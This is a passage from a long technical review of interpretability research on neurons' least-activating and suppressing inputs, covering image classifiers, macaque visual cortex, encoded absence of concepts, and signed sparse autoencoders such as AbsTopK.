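The feature's value alone can't distinguish the tense image from the blank wall, since both are slightly below zero. Hamblin and colleagues therefore consider only images whose value is below zero by less than half the feature's standard deviation, and take the ten with the largest E⁺ + E⁻. In the example, this sum is 18.5 for the tense image and 0.5 for the wall.

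They applied the method to an InceptionV1 unit that earlier researchers had identified as a curve detector. Curves in one orientation excite it, curves in the opposite orientation inhibit it, and patches of uniform colour do neither. Some tense images are easy to understand because they contain an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another. In others, the excitation and inhibition come from different channels at the same position, so a map of where they occur doesn't explain the image. For these cases, they compute two new images, one exaggerating the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

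The XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, is a simple case in which inhibition prevents a false response. A network can compute it with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

If only a is on, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. If both inputs are on, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so E⁺ and E⁻ are both 2 and cancel. Without the negative weight, the output would be 2. Hamblin and colleagues trained a small network on six such pairs of inputs and found this pattern when it had 12 hidden neurons, enough for two per pair.

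### The same pattern from superposition

Large values of E⁺ and E⁻ can come from inhibition that is useful to the feature, but they can also come from superposition, in which features share neurons and so affect each other's readings.

To show this, Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six numbers. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), 12 hidden neurons can do this exactly without negative outgoing weights. In the network with 12, each input excited its own output and had no effect on the others. In networks with 10, 8 or 6 hidden neurons, an input also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. The two effects roughly cancelled or inhibition was stronger, so the network still worked when only one input was active. But for those outputs, that input would look like a maximally tense image.

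In a real classifier, nobody knows in advance which features are unrelated, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign. If superposition causes the pattern, the same images should produce it for many features. They selected images for 20 random units per layer and measured

uniqueness = number of different images selected / (number of units × images per unit)

If 20 units have 100 images each and the 2,000 selections include 1,500 different images, uniqueness is 0.75. If all the units have the same 100 images, it is 0.05.

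Uniqueness was close to 1 in every layer of InceptionV1 for the most exciting images, but much lower in the deeper layers for the images with the largest E⁺ + E⁻. Some images were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units. They tended to show one clear subject, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle, which makes it less likely that they ranked high simply because they contained many things. Ranking images by the sum of squared contributions, which gives more weight to a few strong contributions than to many weak ones, reduced the overlap somewhat.

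Superposition is a plausible explanation, but the measure can't prove it. A dog's face might instead inhibit many late units because the inhibition helps each of them distinguish its own subject from a dog's face. Anyone using tense images to explain a late unit should at least check whether the same images come up for unrelated units.

### Showing people both extremes

Other experiments showed people examples from both ends of a unit's range and tested how well they could predict its response to new images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by the mean pre-activation of InceptionV1 channels. Participants saw nine images from each end and then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. They were right 92 per cent of the time when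 the examples were photographs and 82 per cent when the examples were synthetic images, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of examples and whether they included images from the low end of the activation range. Accuracy rose from 73 per cent with a single strongly activating photograph to 91 per cent with nine photographs from each end. Showing more examples and including the low end both tended to help, more so with photographs than with computed images.

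Some participants in the first experiment said that if one of the two new photographs looked like the inhibiting examples, they chose the other. This worked well because the wrong answer was always one of the 20 photographs that activated the channel least. The inhibiting examples might have helped much less if the wrong answer had been an ordinary photograph.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a harder task and showed only examples that strongly activate the channel. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different square in each. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. They were right 60 per cent of the time without examples and 66 to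 67 per cent with them, whether the examples were photographs or computed images. The most exciting images therefore gave little help in judging which part of a picture matters. The study didn't test whether inhibiting examples would help, but Zimmermann and colleagues note that a complete description of a function generally requires more than its extremes.

A later experiment, in *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem with the wrong answers. Participants chose which of two images gave the larger response, and the two responses differed by a small, medium or large amount. Half of the tasks used units from a middle layer of ResNet50, and the rest used models of neurons in V4, an area of visual cortex that responds to shapes, textures and colours. Participants saw 36 examples from the high end, 36 from the low end, 18 from each, or none. They learned the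 right answer after each of the 100 trials in a task.

For the V4 models, people did best when they saw both the most exciting and the most inhibiting images, while seeing only one kind helped about as little as seeing no examples. For the ResNet50 units, people did as well with a mix of both kinds as with the same total number of exciting images, and worse with inhibiting images alone. The experiment covered only ten units of each kind, but the ResNet50 result agrees with the impression of Hamblin and colleagues that a ReLU network's most inhibiting images mean little to people.

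The most inhibiting images can help a network learn to predict a unit's responses. Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to predict the responses of ResNet50 units from 2,000 images. Training on both the most exciting and the most inhibiting images worked much better than training on the most exciting images alone, even when they measured the responses after ReLU. Their explanation is that a network trained only on the images that most excite a dog detector may learn differences between breeds without learning that the detector does not respond to cats and aeroplanes.

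After ReLU, many images tie for the lowest response, so these "lowest" images may have been little more than a sample of images that did not activate the unit. It might therefore be useful to add a few randomly chosen non-activating images to a list of top-activating ones, even where the exact minimum has no meaning.

### Suppression in visual cortex

The difference between V4 models and ResNet50 units raises the question of whether real neurons use the low end of their range differently. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 in V4, using two macaques for each area. The animals kept their eyes on a fixed point while 7,500 to 15,000 different images per session appeared for 120 milliseconds each.

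A recording session is too short to show a neuron a million images, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict each neuron's response. They kept only neurons whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with their average recorded responses on images not used for training. This left 98 per cent of the V1 neurons but only 52 per cent of the V4 neurons. They then ran 1.2 million photographs through the models and computed images to maximize or minimize each predicted response. They gave all images the same overall pixel energy so that differences in contrast would not dominate the results.

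Some neurons responded strongly to a few images and barely to the rest, while the responses of others varied gradually across most images. The researchers separated the two groups by the skewness of their responses, which is high when a distribution has a single long tail, and called neurons with a skewness below 2 non-sparse. About 71 per cent of the V1 neurons and 82 per cent of the V4 neurons were non-sparse. The neurons formed a continuum, so the cut-off is a convenience.

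For non-sparse neurons, the images with the lowest predicted responses had recognisable features. In V1, they differed from the exciting images in orientation, spatial frequency, phase (the position of light and dark bands) or texture. In V4, they showed particular contours, colours and textures. As measured by a model trained on human similarity judgements, the ten lowest images were significantly more alike than random images for 281 of 315 non-sparse V1 neurons and for all 168 in V4. The corresponding numbers for the ten highest images were 293 and 168.

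They also simulated the two textbook types of V1 neuron for comparison. For a simulated simple cell, which responds to an edge at an exact position, the images that drew the lowest responses were shifted versions of the preferred pattern. For a simulated complex cell, which tolerates such shifts, those images had no common pattern. Neither type accounts for the variety of suppressing features in the real V1 neurons.

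The least activating images also helped to predict a neuron's intermediate responses. In V4, an image's similarity to a neuron's most and least activating images explained 23 per cent of the variation in predicted responses for non-sparse neurons and 13 per cent for sparse ones. Replacing the least activating images with random ones made the predictions worse for non-sparse neurons but hardly changed them for sparse neurons.

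### Checks on real neurons

Most of these results describe the models, so Franke and colleagues compared them with recorded responses to 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4. For non-sparse neurons, the test image with the lowest predicted response usually had a low recorded response, below the neuron's rate for a grey screen. For sparse neurons, that image could rank anywhere among the recorded responses. This would be expected if sparse neurons are nearly silent for most images, because the differences between their lowest responses would then be mostly noise. They also found that separately trained models agreed on which images were extreme.

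Gondur and colleagues tested the most suppressing images in V4 of two other macaques, which the study above didn't do with the images from its large search. They searched 500,000 photographs for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and showed the animal about ten of each in the next session. The typical neuron's response to the suppressing images was at the 5.5th percentile of its responses to random photographs, and its response to the exciting images was at the 98.5th. The suppressing images also lowered activity below its level during the grey screen that followed. This is good evidence that the suppression is real and that the images are not merely featureless. However, some electrodes probably picked up several neurons at once, so some results may not belong to a single neuron.

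The suppressing features in V4 are also fairly easy to put into words. *Letting the neural code speak* used the models of Franke and colleagues and had a language model describe what the 15 least activating images for each neuron had in common. An image generator then made new pictures from the descriptions. For 97.6 per cent of V4 neurons, these pictures brought the predicted response below the 5th percentile of responses to natural images. In V1, this worked for only 56 per cent, perhaps because fine differences in stripes and edges are hard to describe. No animal saw the generated pictures, so the test shows only that the descriptions fit the models.

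eLife published the study by Franke and colleagues with its reviews. One reviewer called it comprehensive and convincing. The other objected that the models failed to capture about half of the V4 neurons, which could cast doubt on the V4 results. The researchers attributed the failures to the greater complexity of V4 and to missing information, such as the surroundings of the cropped images, and noted that they had excluded those neurons. The exclusion protects the results for the remaining neurons but does not show how common such suppression is in V4 as a whole.

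The same reviewer doubted that equal pixel energy rules out contrast effects, and the researchers weakened that claim. The reviewer also noted that earlier studies had found suppression by particular features, and asked what the new dimensions of suppression were and how they arise. The revised paper cites more earlier work but still doesn't identify the circuits responsible or systematically measure how a neuron's exciting and suppressing features are related.

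Gondur and colleagues looked for a relation between exciting and suppressing features in 219 V4 models and found almost none. Two neurons with similar exciting features usually had different suppressing ones. V4 neurons show that the two kinds of feature can be unrelated and still both be informative. This weakens the argument that the most inhibiting images in InceptionV1 are meaningless because people failed to guess them from the most exciting ones, or the reverse.

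### A resting rate above zero

The argument about what ReLU discards is harder to answer with evidence from the brain. A neuron's firing rate can't go below zero, just as a ReLU's output can't. But many non-sparse neurons fire at a noticeable rate even when the screen is grey, so suppression can lower that rate, and the cells that receive their signals can respond to the drop.

In the invented example below, drive is the combined effect of excitation and inhibition on a neuron. One neuron rests at 20 spikes a second and another at zero. The last column shows a ReLU unit with a bias of −10.

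| Drive | Resting rate 20 | Resting rate 0 | ReLU, bias −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| −15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| −30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first neuron responds differently to a drive of −15 than to no drive. Even its response is the same at −30 as at any stronger suppression, so its low end is informative only over a limited range. Like the ReLU unit, the neuron with a resting rate of zero gives the same output for inhibition as for no drive, which fits the finding that the models couldn't identify the images that activate sparse neurons least.

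A positive bias can act like a resting rate. A ReLU unit with a bias of 20 would give the same four outputs as the first neuron, and if its drive never fell below −20, it would never switch off. The important property, in a brain or an artificial network, is therefore how often the unit is above zero. Gondur and colleagues compared the two by skewness, where a value near 0 indicates a tail on both sides and about 2 or more indicates one tail. IT (inferotemporal cortex) comes after V4 in the visual system.

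| Neurons or units | Median skewness |
|---|---|
| V1 | 1.17 |
| V4 | 0.87 |
| IT | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 after ReLU, early layer | 0.99 |
| ResNet50 after ReLU, middle layer | 2.06 |
| ResNet50 after ReLU, late layer | 4.43 |

The early ResNet50 units resemble the V1 neurons, but the two systems change in opposite directions at later stages. The finding about cortex is therefore a reason to check the low end of the activation range in early units, but a much weaker reason to check it in late ones.

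A unit's values before ReLU include negative ones, but this doesn't make the unit behave like a V4 neuron. Gondur and colleagues predicted V4 responses from weighted sums of ResNet50 values. The predictions were worse with values from before ReLU than with values from after it, and worst with only the negative values. The features that suppress V4 neurons therefore don't seem to match those that drive ResNet50 units far below zero.

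In another experiment, Gondur and colleagues trained a small network to recognise objects from the responses of either V4 models or ResNet50 units. When they removed the low end of the responses, they needed 2.5 times as many V4 models to reach the same accuracy, or 1.6 times as many ResNet50 units, whose values were read before ReLU. They conclude from the lower ratio that the low end of the ResNet50 responses contains little information about the object. However, a ratio above 1 suggests that it contains some, which ReLU removes before it reaches ResNet50's later layers.

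## Finding concepts whose absence a neuron signals

A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input would lower the neuron's value. Hesse and colleagues, who proposed this definition, found this effect in almost every channel they tested in the last layers of two ReLU image classifiers. A list of top-activating inputs doesn't reveal these concepts, because it consists of inputs that lack them. The effect on the classifiers' predictions seems to be much smaller than the effect on single channels, but in one experiment with skin-lesion photographs it determined many of the predictions.

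### A positive and a negative weight

Suppose a neuron helps to recognise Irish setters. It receives a value a from a neuron that detects reddish fur and a value b from one that detects a spaniel's snout. The weights are 2 and −3, and there is no bias:

z = 2a − 3b

| Picture | Reddish fur (a) | Spaniel snout (b) | Pre-activation | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish setter | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
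| Sussex spaniel | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Black spaniel | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top-activating pictures show reddish fur. They contain no spaniel snouts, but they also contain no teapots or bridges, so we can't tell from them that snouts matter. The picture with the lowest pre-activation does contain a spaniel snout.

The definition compares the same input with and without the concept, so the result can depend on what else the input contains. Adding a spaniel's snout to the setter picture lowers the neuron's output from 2 to 0, but adding one to the car picture lowers only the pre-activation, from 0 to −3, and leaves the output at 0. After ReLU, a concept can lower a neuron's output only if that output would be positive without the concept.

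In this example the excitation comes from another concept, but Hesse and colleagues note that it can also come from the bias or from an average over the previous layer. With a bias of 2 and no weight for fur, the formula would be z = 2 − 3b. Every picture without a spaniel would then tie for the highest value, so the top-activating pictures would be an arbitrary selection of these, with nothing obvious in common.

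### Two ways to find candidates

Feature visualisation by minimisation means finding the input that gives a neuron its lowest pre-activation. In their experiments on photographs, Hesse and colleagues did this by searching a dataset:

1. Move a window of 48 by 48 pixels across each photograph in steps of 16 pixels.
2. Record the neuron's pre-activation for each patch.
3. Keep the patches with the lowest values, in this case eight.

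One can also compute an image that minimises a neuron's activation by reversing the direction of each step in activation maximisation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about computing images that activate neurons, warns that maximisation produces noise and fine repeating patterns unless one restricts the search to more natural images. Minimisation presumably has the same problem, but patches taken from real images do not.

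The other procedure uses attribution, which divides a class score among the parts of an input, much as Hamblin and colleagues divided a feature's value among the units of an earlier layer. In the setter picture, the spaniel snout has the value 0 and the weight −3, so its attribution is −3 × 0 = 0, although its absence helps the setter score. Non-target attribution therefore uses pictures of other classes:

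1. Choose a class, such as Irish setter.
2. Take pictures of other classes, such as spaniels.
3. Compute the attribution for the setter score on those pictures, instead of for their own class.
4. Mark the regions with strongly negative attributions.

On the black spaniel, the snout now gets −3 × 1 = −3.

Negative attributions and low pre-activations only identify candidate concepts. Attributions can be noisy, so a region with a negative one may not suppress the score. A patch with a low pre-activation may merely lack anything that excites the neuron. To confirm a candidate, a researcher has to add it to an input that excites the neuron and check that the neuron's value falls more than it does after an unrelated addition.

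Non-target attribution also requires a lot of computation. With 1,000 classes and 50,000 photographs, it would take about 50 million attribution maps. Hesse and colleagues reduced this number by using minimisation first to find the ten patches that activated each channel least, then computing attributions only on the photographs that contained them. The average negative attribution on these photographs was about 1.6 times as large as on random ones.

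### A network that detects a green pixel

Hesse and colleagues tried both procedures on a small network whose weights are easy to inspect. They trained it on 20,000 black images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 red, blue or mixed pixels. Half of the images also had one green pixel. The network had to put the images with a green pixel in class 1 and the rest in class 2, so class 2 is defined by the absence of green.

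The network's first layer has one channel for green and one for red and blue. The class 2 score weights the red and blue channel positively and the green channel negatively. For example, if each red or blue pixel added 1 and a green pixel subtracted 20, an image with ten red or blue pixels would score 10 without a green pixel and −10 with one. In the trained network, adding a green pixel to class 2 images lowered their average score from 0.22 to −0.11.

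The patch that most activates the class 2 score contains only red and blue, and so do the regions that ordinary attribution marks on class 2 images. Someone using only these methods would conclude that the score detects red and blue pixels, although both classes contain equally many of them. The least activating patch contains the green pixel, and attribution for class 2 on a class 1 image gives that pixel a negative value.

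A counterfactual method, which finds the region that changes the prediction when swapped between two images, also identified the green pixel. But this doesn't show whether green raises the class 1 score, lowers the class 2 score or does both.

More surprisingly, red pixels lowered the score for class 1, although they carry no information about the class. The network has no biases, so these pixels may set the threshold that a bias normally would. A network can therefore encode the absence of a concept even when that absence does not help identify the class.

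### Pasting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues also tested larger networks, namely the convolutional ReLU networks VGG19 and ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They took the 100 photographs that most activated each channel in the last layer before classification, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph, and averaged the channels' values.

| Network | Unchanged photograph | With random patch | With most activating patch | With least activating patch |
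|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Any pasted patch covers part of the picture and makes it look unnatural, so the random patch is the right comparison. The least activating patch lowered the value about seven times as much as the random one in VGG19 and ResNet-50, but only 2.5 times as much in ViT-B/16. The least activating patch had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, but on only 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16.

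The transformer's values are also measured differently from those of the convolutional networks, where a channel's value is the mean over its map. ViT-B/16 classifies a picture from a special token that hardly reacted to the patches, so a neuron's value in the transformer is its lowest over all tokens. This minimum is sensitive to suppression at a single token, but it can't show that the rest of the network responds to that suppression. The most activating patch didn't raise the transformer's values because a high value at one token doesn't usually change the minimum.

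The result for the convolutional networks probably overstates the effect that reaches later steps. With larger patches of 64 by 64 pixels, the averages fell to −0.38 in VGG19 and −0.09 in ResNet-50, which is possible only if the values come from before ReLU. If a map has the value 1 at all 49 positions and a patch lowers four of them to −8, the mean falls from 1 to 0.27 before ReLU, but only to 0.92 after it. ResNet-50 also adds the block's input before applying ReLU, which could raise or lower the result.

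A further test on ResNet-50 measured predictions instead. For each correctly classified photograph, Hesse and colleagues found the channel that mattered most and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches near the border. This changed 84 per cent of the predictions, while random patches changed 8 per cent. But a patch that suppresses a setter channel may show a spaniel, and the network may then predict "spaniel" because the patch contains one. When they capped every neuron's activation at its original value, the least activating patches changed 8.2 per cent of predictions and random ones 3.5 per cent.

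Suppression alone therefore changed about five more predictions in a hundred than random patches did. Hesse and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate because they chose the patches for only one channel per photograph. The difference is still good evidence that encoded absences affect what a ReLU network predicts, but the 84 per cent mostly reflects other effects.

The strength of suppression also varied between ResNet-50's four blocks.

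| Block | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Last | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The effect is proportionally strongest in the first and last blocks. The last block's result is notable because people in Hamblin and colleagues' experiment found it hard to guess what inhibits a late InceptionV1 feature from what excites it. A pattern can evidently suppress a channel even if its connection to the channel isn't obvious.

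Some of the connections do make sense. Hesse and colleagues looked at ResNet-50 channels that were important for a particular class and found that the least activating patches often came from similar classes. For example, patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed one channel important for border collies. This suppression would help the network separate classes that share most of their features. However, the paper illustrates the pattern with three channels, and the researchers hand-picked three of the eight patches for each channel to show a single concept.

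### Labels that contain NOT

The compositional labels of Mu and Andreas can contain NOT, so they seem to offer a simpler way to find concepts that suppress a neuron. One unit in a scene classifier received the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Of the 88 units whose labels Mu and Andreas judged meaningful, ten had a label that excluded one concept from another in this way.

The search picks the label whose area best overlaps the unit's top 0.5 per cent of values, measured by intersection over union (IoU). Suppose 1,000 pixels show water, 400 of them blue, and the unit's highest values cover 500 of the other 600. "Water" has an IoU of 500 / 1,000 = 0.5, while "water AND NOT blue" has 500 / 600 = 0.83. The search therefore prefers the second label, but the scores would be the same whether blue water suppressed the unit or excited it slightly too little to reach the top 0.5 per cent.

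The search can also miss real suppressors. As La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) explain in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, "A AND NOT B" removes from A only the pixels it shares with B. If the two never overlap, the label covers the same area as A alone. No pixel belongs to both a setter's snout and a spaniel's, so "setter snout AND NOT spaniel snout" could not score higher than "setter snout", however strongly spaniels suppress the unit.

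A better search wouldn't solve this, because even the highest overlap isn't evidence of suppression. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always finds the label with the highest overlap, and showed that 10 to 40 per cent of labels from earlier searches were not the best when concepts overlapped. The weighted sums of Oikarinen and Weng have a different limit, since they fit values after ReLU.

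Hesse and colleagues included NOT labels in their patch test, using only channels that had one. In VGG19, the average was 2.53 with a random patch and 2.51 with a patch showing the excluded concept. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with either patch. The excluded concepts therefore did not noticeably suppress the channels more than random patches did.

Mu and Andreas changed an input in one case, involving a unit labelled as detecting non-blue water that contributed to the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto" in several networks. This shows that the label can help predict a network's behaviour. But recolouring the water also removes the non-blue water that excites the unit, so the experiment can't show whether blue suppresses the unit or the unit only loses its excitation. Mu and Andreas caution against treating their labels as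 proof of cause.

### The missing patch in skin-lesion photographs

An encoded absence can cause errors that are easy to overlook when correcting a network. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied skin-lesion photographs in which about half of the benign cases contain a colourful patch, such as a sticking plaster, and none of the malignant ones do. A network trained on them learned to use the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. When they added a training penalty for giving the patch any importance, the probability of ranking a malignant case above a benign one rose from 0.87 to 0.89 on photographs without patches.

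Hesse and colleagues made the problem more extreme by adding an artificial patch to every benign training photograph and no malignant ones. They compared a network without correction, one with a penalty on the patch's attribution for the benign score, and one with both that penalty and a second penalty on the patch's attribution for the malignant score. The second penalty uses non-target attribution, because it concerns the malignant score on benign photographs. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two classes and five training runs.

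| Correction | Patches on benign cases, as in training | Patches on malignant cases | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Presence only | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

An invented example shows why the first penalty isn't enough. Suppose a malignant lesion without a patch has a benign score of 1 and a malignant score of 2, so the network classifies it as malignant. After the first penalty, adding a patch no longer raises the benign score. But if the patch still lowers the malignant score by 4, the scores become 1 and −2, and the network classifies the lesion as benign. The network is still using the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy.

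This matches the results for malignant photographs with a patch. The network without correction classified none of them correctly, the one with the first penalty 17 per cent, and the one with both penalties 43 per cent. The improvement is large compared with the variation between runs, but the network still misses more than half of these cases. On photographs without patches, the network with both penalties had an average accuracy of 0.81, the same as a network trained without any patches. From that figure alone, the bias would appear to be gone.

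Correcting for absence also helped when the bias affected only half of the training photographs. With the bias reversed, accuracy was 0.41 without correction, 0.46 with the first penalty and 0.64 with both penalties. In a vision transformer trained with the full bias, the second penalty helped much less, raising accuracy from 0.56 to 0.60.

The suppressed neuron in this experiment is a class score, which doesn't pass through ReLU, so a drop from 2 to −2 isn't cut off at 0. Listing the inputs that lower a class score most is therefore useful even in a network that uses ReLU everywhere else.

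### Artificial patches, mixed concepts and signs

Pasting a patch is a crude way to add a concept, since the patch has hard edges and covers whatever was there before. In two cases, Hesse and colleagues could compare it with adding the concept the way they had when making the data. Adding a green pixel and pasting a least activating patch each lowered the small network's class 2 score to −0.11. For the skin-lesion network, adding the artificial coloured patch lowered the malignant score from −0.06 to −0.73, while pasting a least activating patch lowered it to −0.98, a drop about 37 per cent larger. This check is not possible for ordinary photographs, because nobody can add a spaniel's snout to a scene and leave everything else unchanged.

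A suppressing pattern may also not correspond to one concept. When Hesse and colleagues showed all eight least activating patches for two ResNet-50 channels, the patches contained several different things. Their definition of a concept allows this, because it includes any group of patterns that have the same effect on a neuron. People add descriptions such as "dog snout" afterwards. The definition also applies to weighted combinations of neurons, which may match a single concept better. But a short label for a channel's suppressors can be too narrow, just as a label based on its top-activating photographs can.

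With tanh or leaky ReLU, even the meaning of a neuron's lowest activations is uncertain. Suppose a tanh neuron has the pre-activation −3b, where b is again the spaniel snout. Its value is 0 without the snout and −0.995 with it, so by the definition it encodes the snout's absence. But if its outgoing weight is −1, it adds 0.995 to the next layer when the snout is present and nothing when it is absent, just like a snout detector with pre-activation 3b and outgoing weight 1. The least activating inputs show what this neuron detects, but the outgoing weights are needed to determine how the network uses it.

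## Whether learned sparse features should carry a sign

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal values as a few active features. Most versions set negative feature values to zero, so only a feature's top-activating inputs are worth ranking. This is a design choice, since the model's values often have both signs, as in the residual stream or the output of gated neurons. A feature that can also be negative can represent two opposite directions. Experiments have given mixed results on whether signed features reconstruct real models' values more accurately, and the positive and negative ends of a signed feature rarely have opposite meanings.

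### Four rules for keeping values

Let x be the list of values to rewrite, such as the residual stream at one token. The encoder computes one number for each feature:

u = Wx + bₑ

A rule then sets most of these numbers to zero, which gives the feature values z. The decoder uses them to rebuild the original list:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and training adjusts the weights and biases to bring x̂ close to x. There are usually several times as many features as values in x, because the aim is to separate features that the model stores in superposition. The table shows what four rules do to u = (3, −5, 1, −0.5).

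| Rule | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Every positive value | 3, 0, 1, 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 2 | Every value of at least θ | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | The k highest values, if positive | 3, 0, 1, 0 |
| AbsTopK, k = 2 | The k largest magnitudes, with their signs | 3, −5, 0, 0 |

ReLU alone may leave many features active, so training adds a penalty on the sum of their values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this penalty falls when the values shrink, even if the same features stay active. JumpReLU and TopK avoid the problem by limiting which features are active instead of how large they are.

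Suppose the four features point in perpendicular directions of length 1, the biases are zero, and x is the sum of these directions multiplied by 3, −5, 1 and −0.5 respectively. TopK drops the −5 and the −0.5, so its squared error is 25 + 0.25 = 25.25. AbsTopK drops the 1 and the −0.5, so its squared error is 1.25. TopK can match this if the dictionary (the set of feature directions) has a fifth feature pointing the opposite way to the second, because that feature has the value 5 and TopK then keeps 5 and 3.

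### Where the sign gets lost

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive all four rules from the problem of finding values z that make

½ × (squared reconstruction error) + λ × penalty(z)

as small as possible. Starting from z = 0, one step of a standard method computes u and then picks the z that minimises ½ × (squared distance between z and u) + λ × penalty(z). An autoencoder does the same in one pass, except that it learns W separately from D.

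For JumpReLU, the penalty is the number of non-zero features, weighted by λ. With λ = 2, keeping a feature of value u adds 2 to the objective, and setting it to zero adds u²/2. That is 4.5 for the value 3 and 0.5 for the value 1, so the rule keeps the 3 and drops the 1. The two amounts are equal when |u| = θ = √(2λ) = 2. Dropping the −5 adds 12.5, so the penalty alone would keep it, but the derivation of JumpReLU also requires every z to be zero or more, so the −5 is set to zero. TopK has the same requirement, together with a limit of k non-zero features. Removing the requirement and keeping the limit gives AbsTopK.

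Sparse features don't have to be non-negative. Zhu and colleagues argue that requiring them to be splits opposite concepts, such as male and female, into two features or loses one of the concepts. They compared sentences that differed only in using "man" or "woman" and found an AbsTopK feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

### AbsTopK on four language models

Zhu and colleagues trained autoencoders with JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error in most of their comparisons. They also tested the features' usefulness in several ways. One test measures how well a few features identify a known concept, such as a text's language or topic. Another measures how much zeroing the gender features corrects a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man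 and every nurse is a woman. The table averages the published scores over the eight layers.

| Test | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a concept | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The first difference is small and inconsistent across layers. AbsTopK scored best in six layers and worst in the other two. The second difference is more convincing because AbsTopK scored best in all eight.

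They also used the features to make models refuse harmful requests. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, and TopK raised it to 78.2. The general knowledge score fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK. A direction computed from labelled examples did about as well as AbsTopK, scoring 80.6 on safety and 75.8 on general knowledge.

### The opposite result on real activations

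*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compared TopK and AbsTopK, with 4,096 features each, on two synthetic datasets and on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision transformer DINOv2.

| Data | Error with TopK | Error with AbsTopK | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | 0.447 | 0.318 | −29% |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 | −15% |
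| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | +7% |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | +8% |

The paper's text gives the synthetic improvement as around 30 to 40 per cent, but its table gives the smaller figures above. The synthetic test also favours signed features. Nelson and colleagues built the data from 4,096 directions, each of which could take a positive or negative value. AbsTopK had one feature for each direction, while TopK would have needed 8,192 to cover both signs. The experiment shows that signed features help when every concept has an exact opposite, but it doesn't measure how often concepts in a real model have one.

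On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK also did worse than TopK at removing misleading associations (0.330 against 0.381), the task on which Zhu and colleagues had found AbsTopK's clearest advantage. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test may favour TopK, because a value of zero clearly means that a concept is absent only if features can't be negative.

AbsTopK made the results more repeatable. When two autoencoders were trained on Pythia-160M from different random starting points, the average similarity between matched feature directions was 0.873 with AbsTopK and 0.813 with TopK. The overlap between the sets of active features was also higher, at 0.63 compared with 0.40 for TopK. This matters because a feature's label is less useful if the feature disappears when someone repeats the training.

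Nelson and colleagues attribute the conflict over reconstruction to possible differences in training, and the two setups do differ in several ways.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Nelson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features per value in x | 16 | 5.3 |
| Active features per value in x | About 0.1 in the main setup | 0.05 |
| Training steps on language models | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| Examples per step | 4,096 | 2,048 |
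| Extra loss to revive unused features | Not in the stated objective | Yes |

The extra loss is a more plausible cause of the conflict than the dictionary size or the number of active features. With TopK, a feature can become useless ("dead") if it never ranks among the k highest, whereas an AbsTopK feature can stay in use through large positive or large negative values. A loss that revives dead features would then help TopK more and could remove AbsTopK's advantage. This is only a guess, because neither comparison changes the extra loss on its own. Dictionary size is an unlikely explanation because a smaller dictionary should benefit more from features that work in both directions. The number of active features doesn't seem to explain the conflict either, since Zhu and colleagues also tried much smaller values of k.

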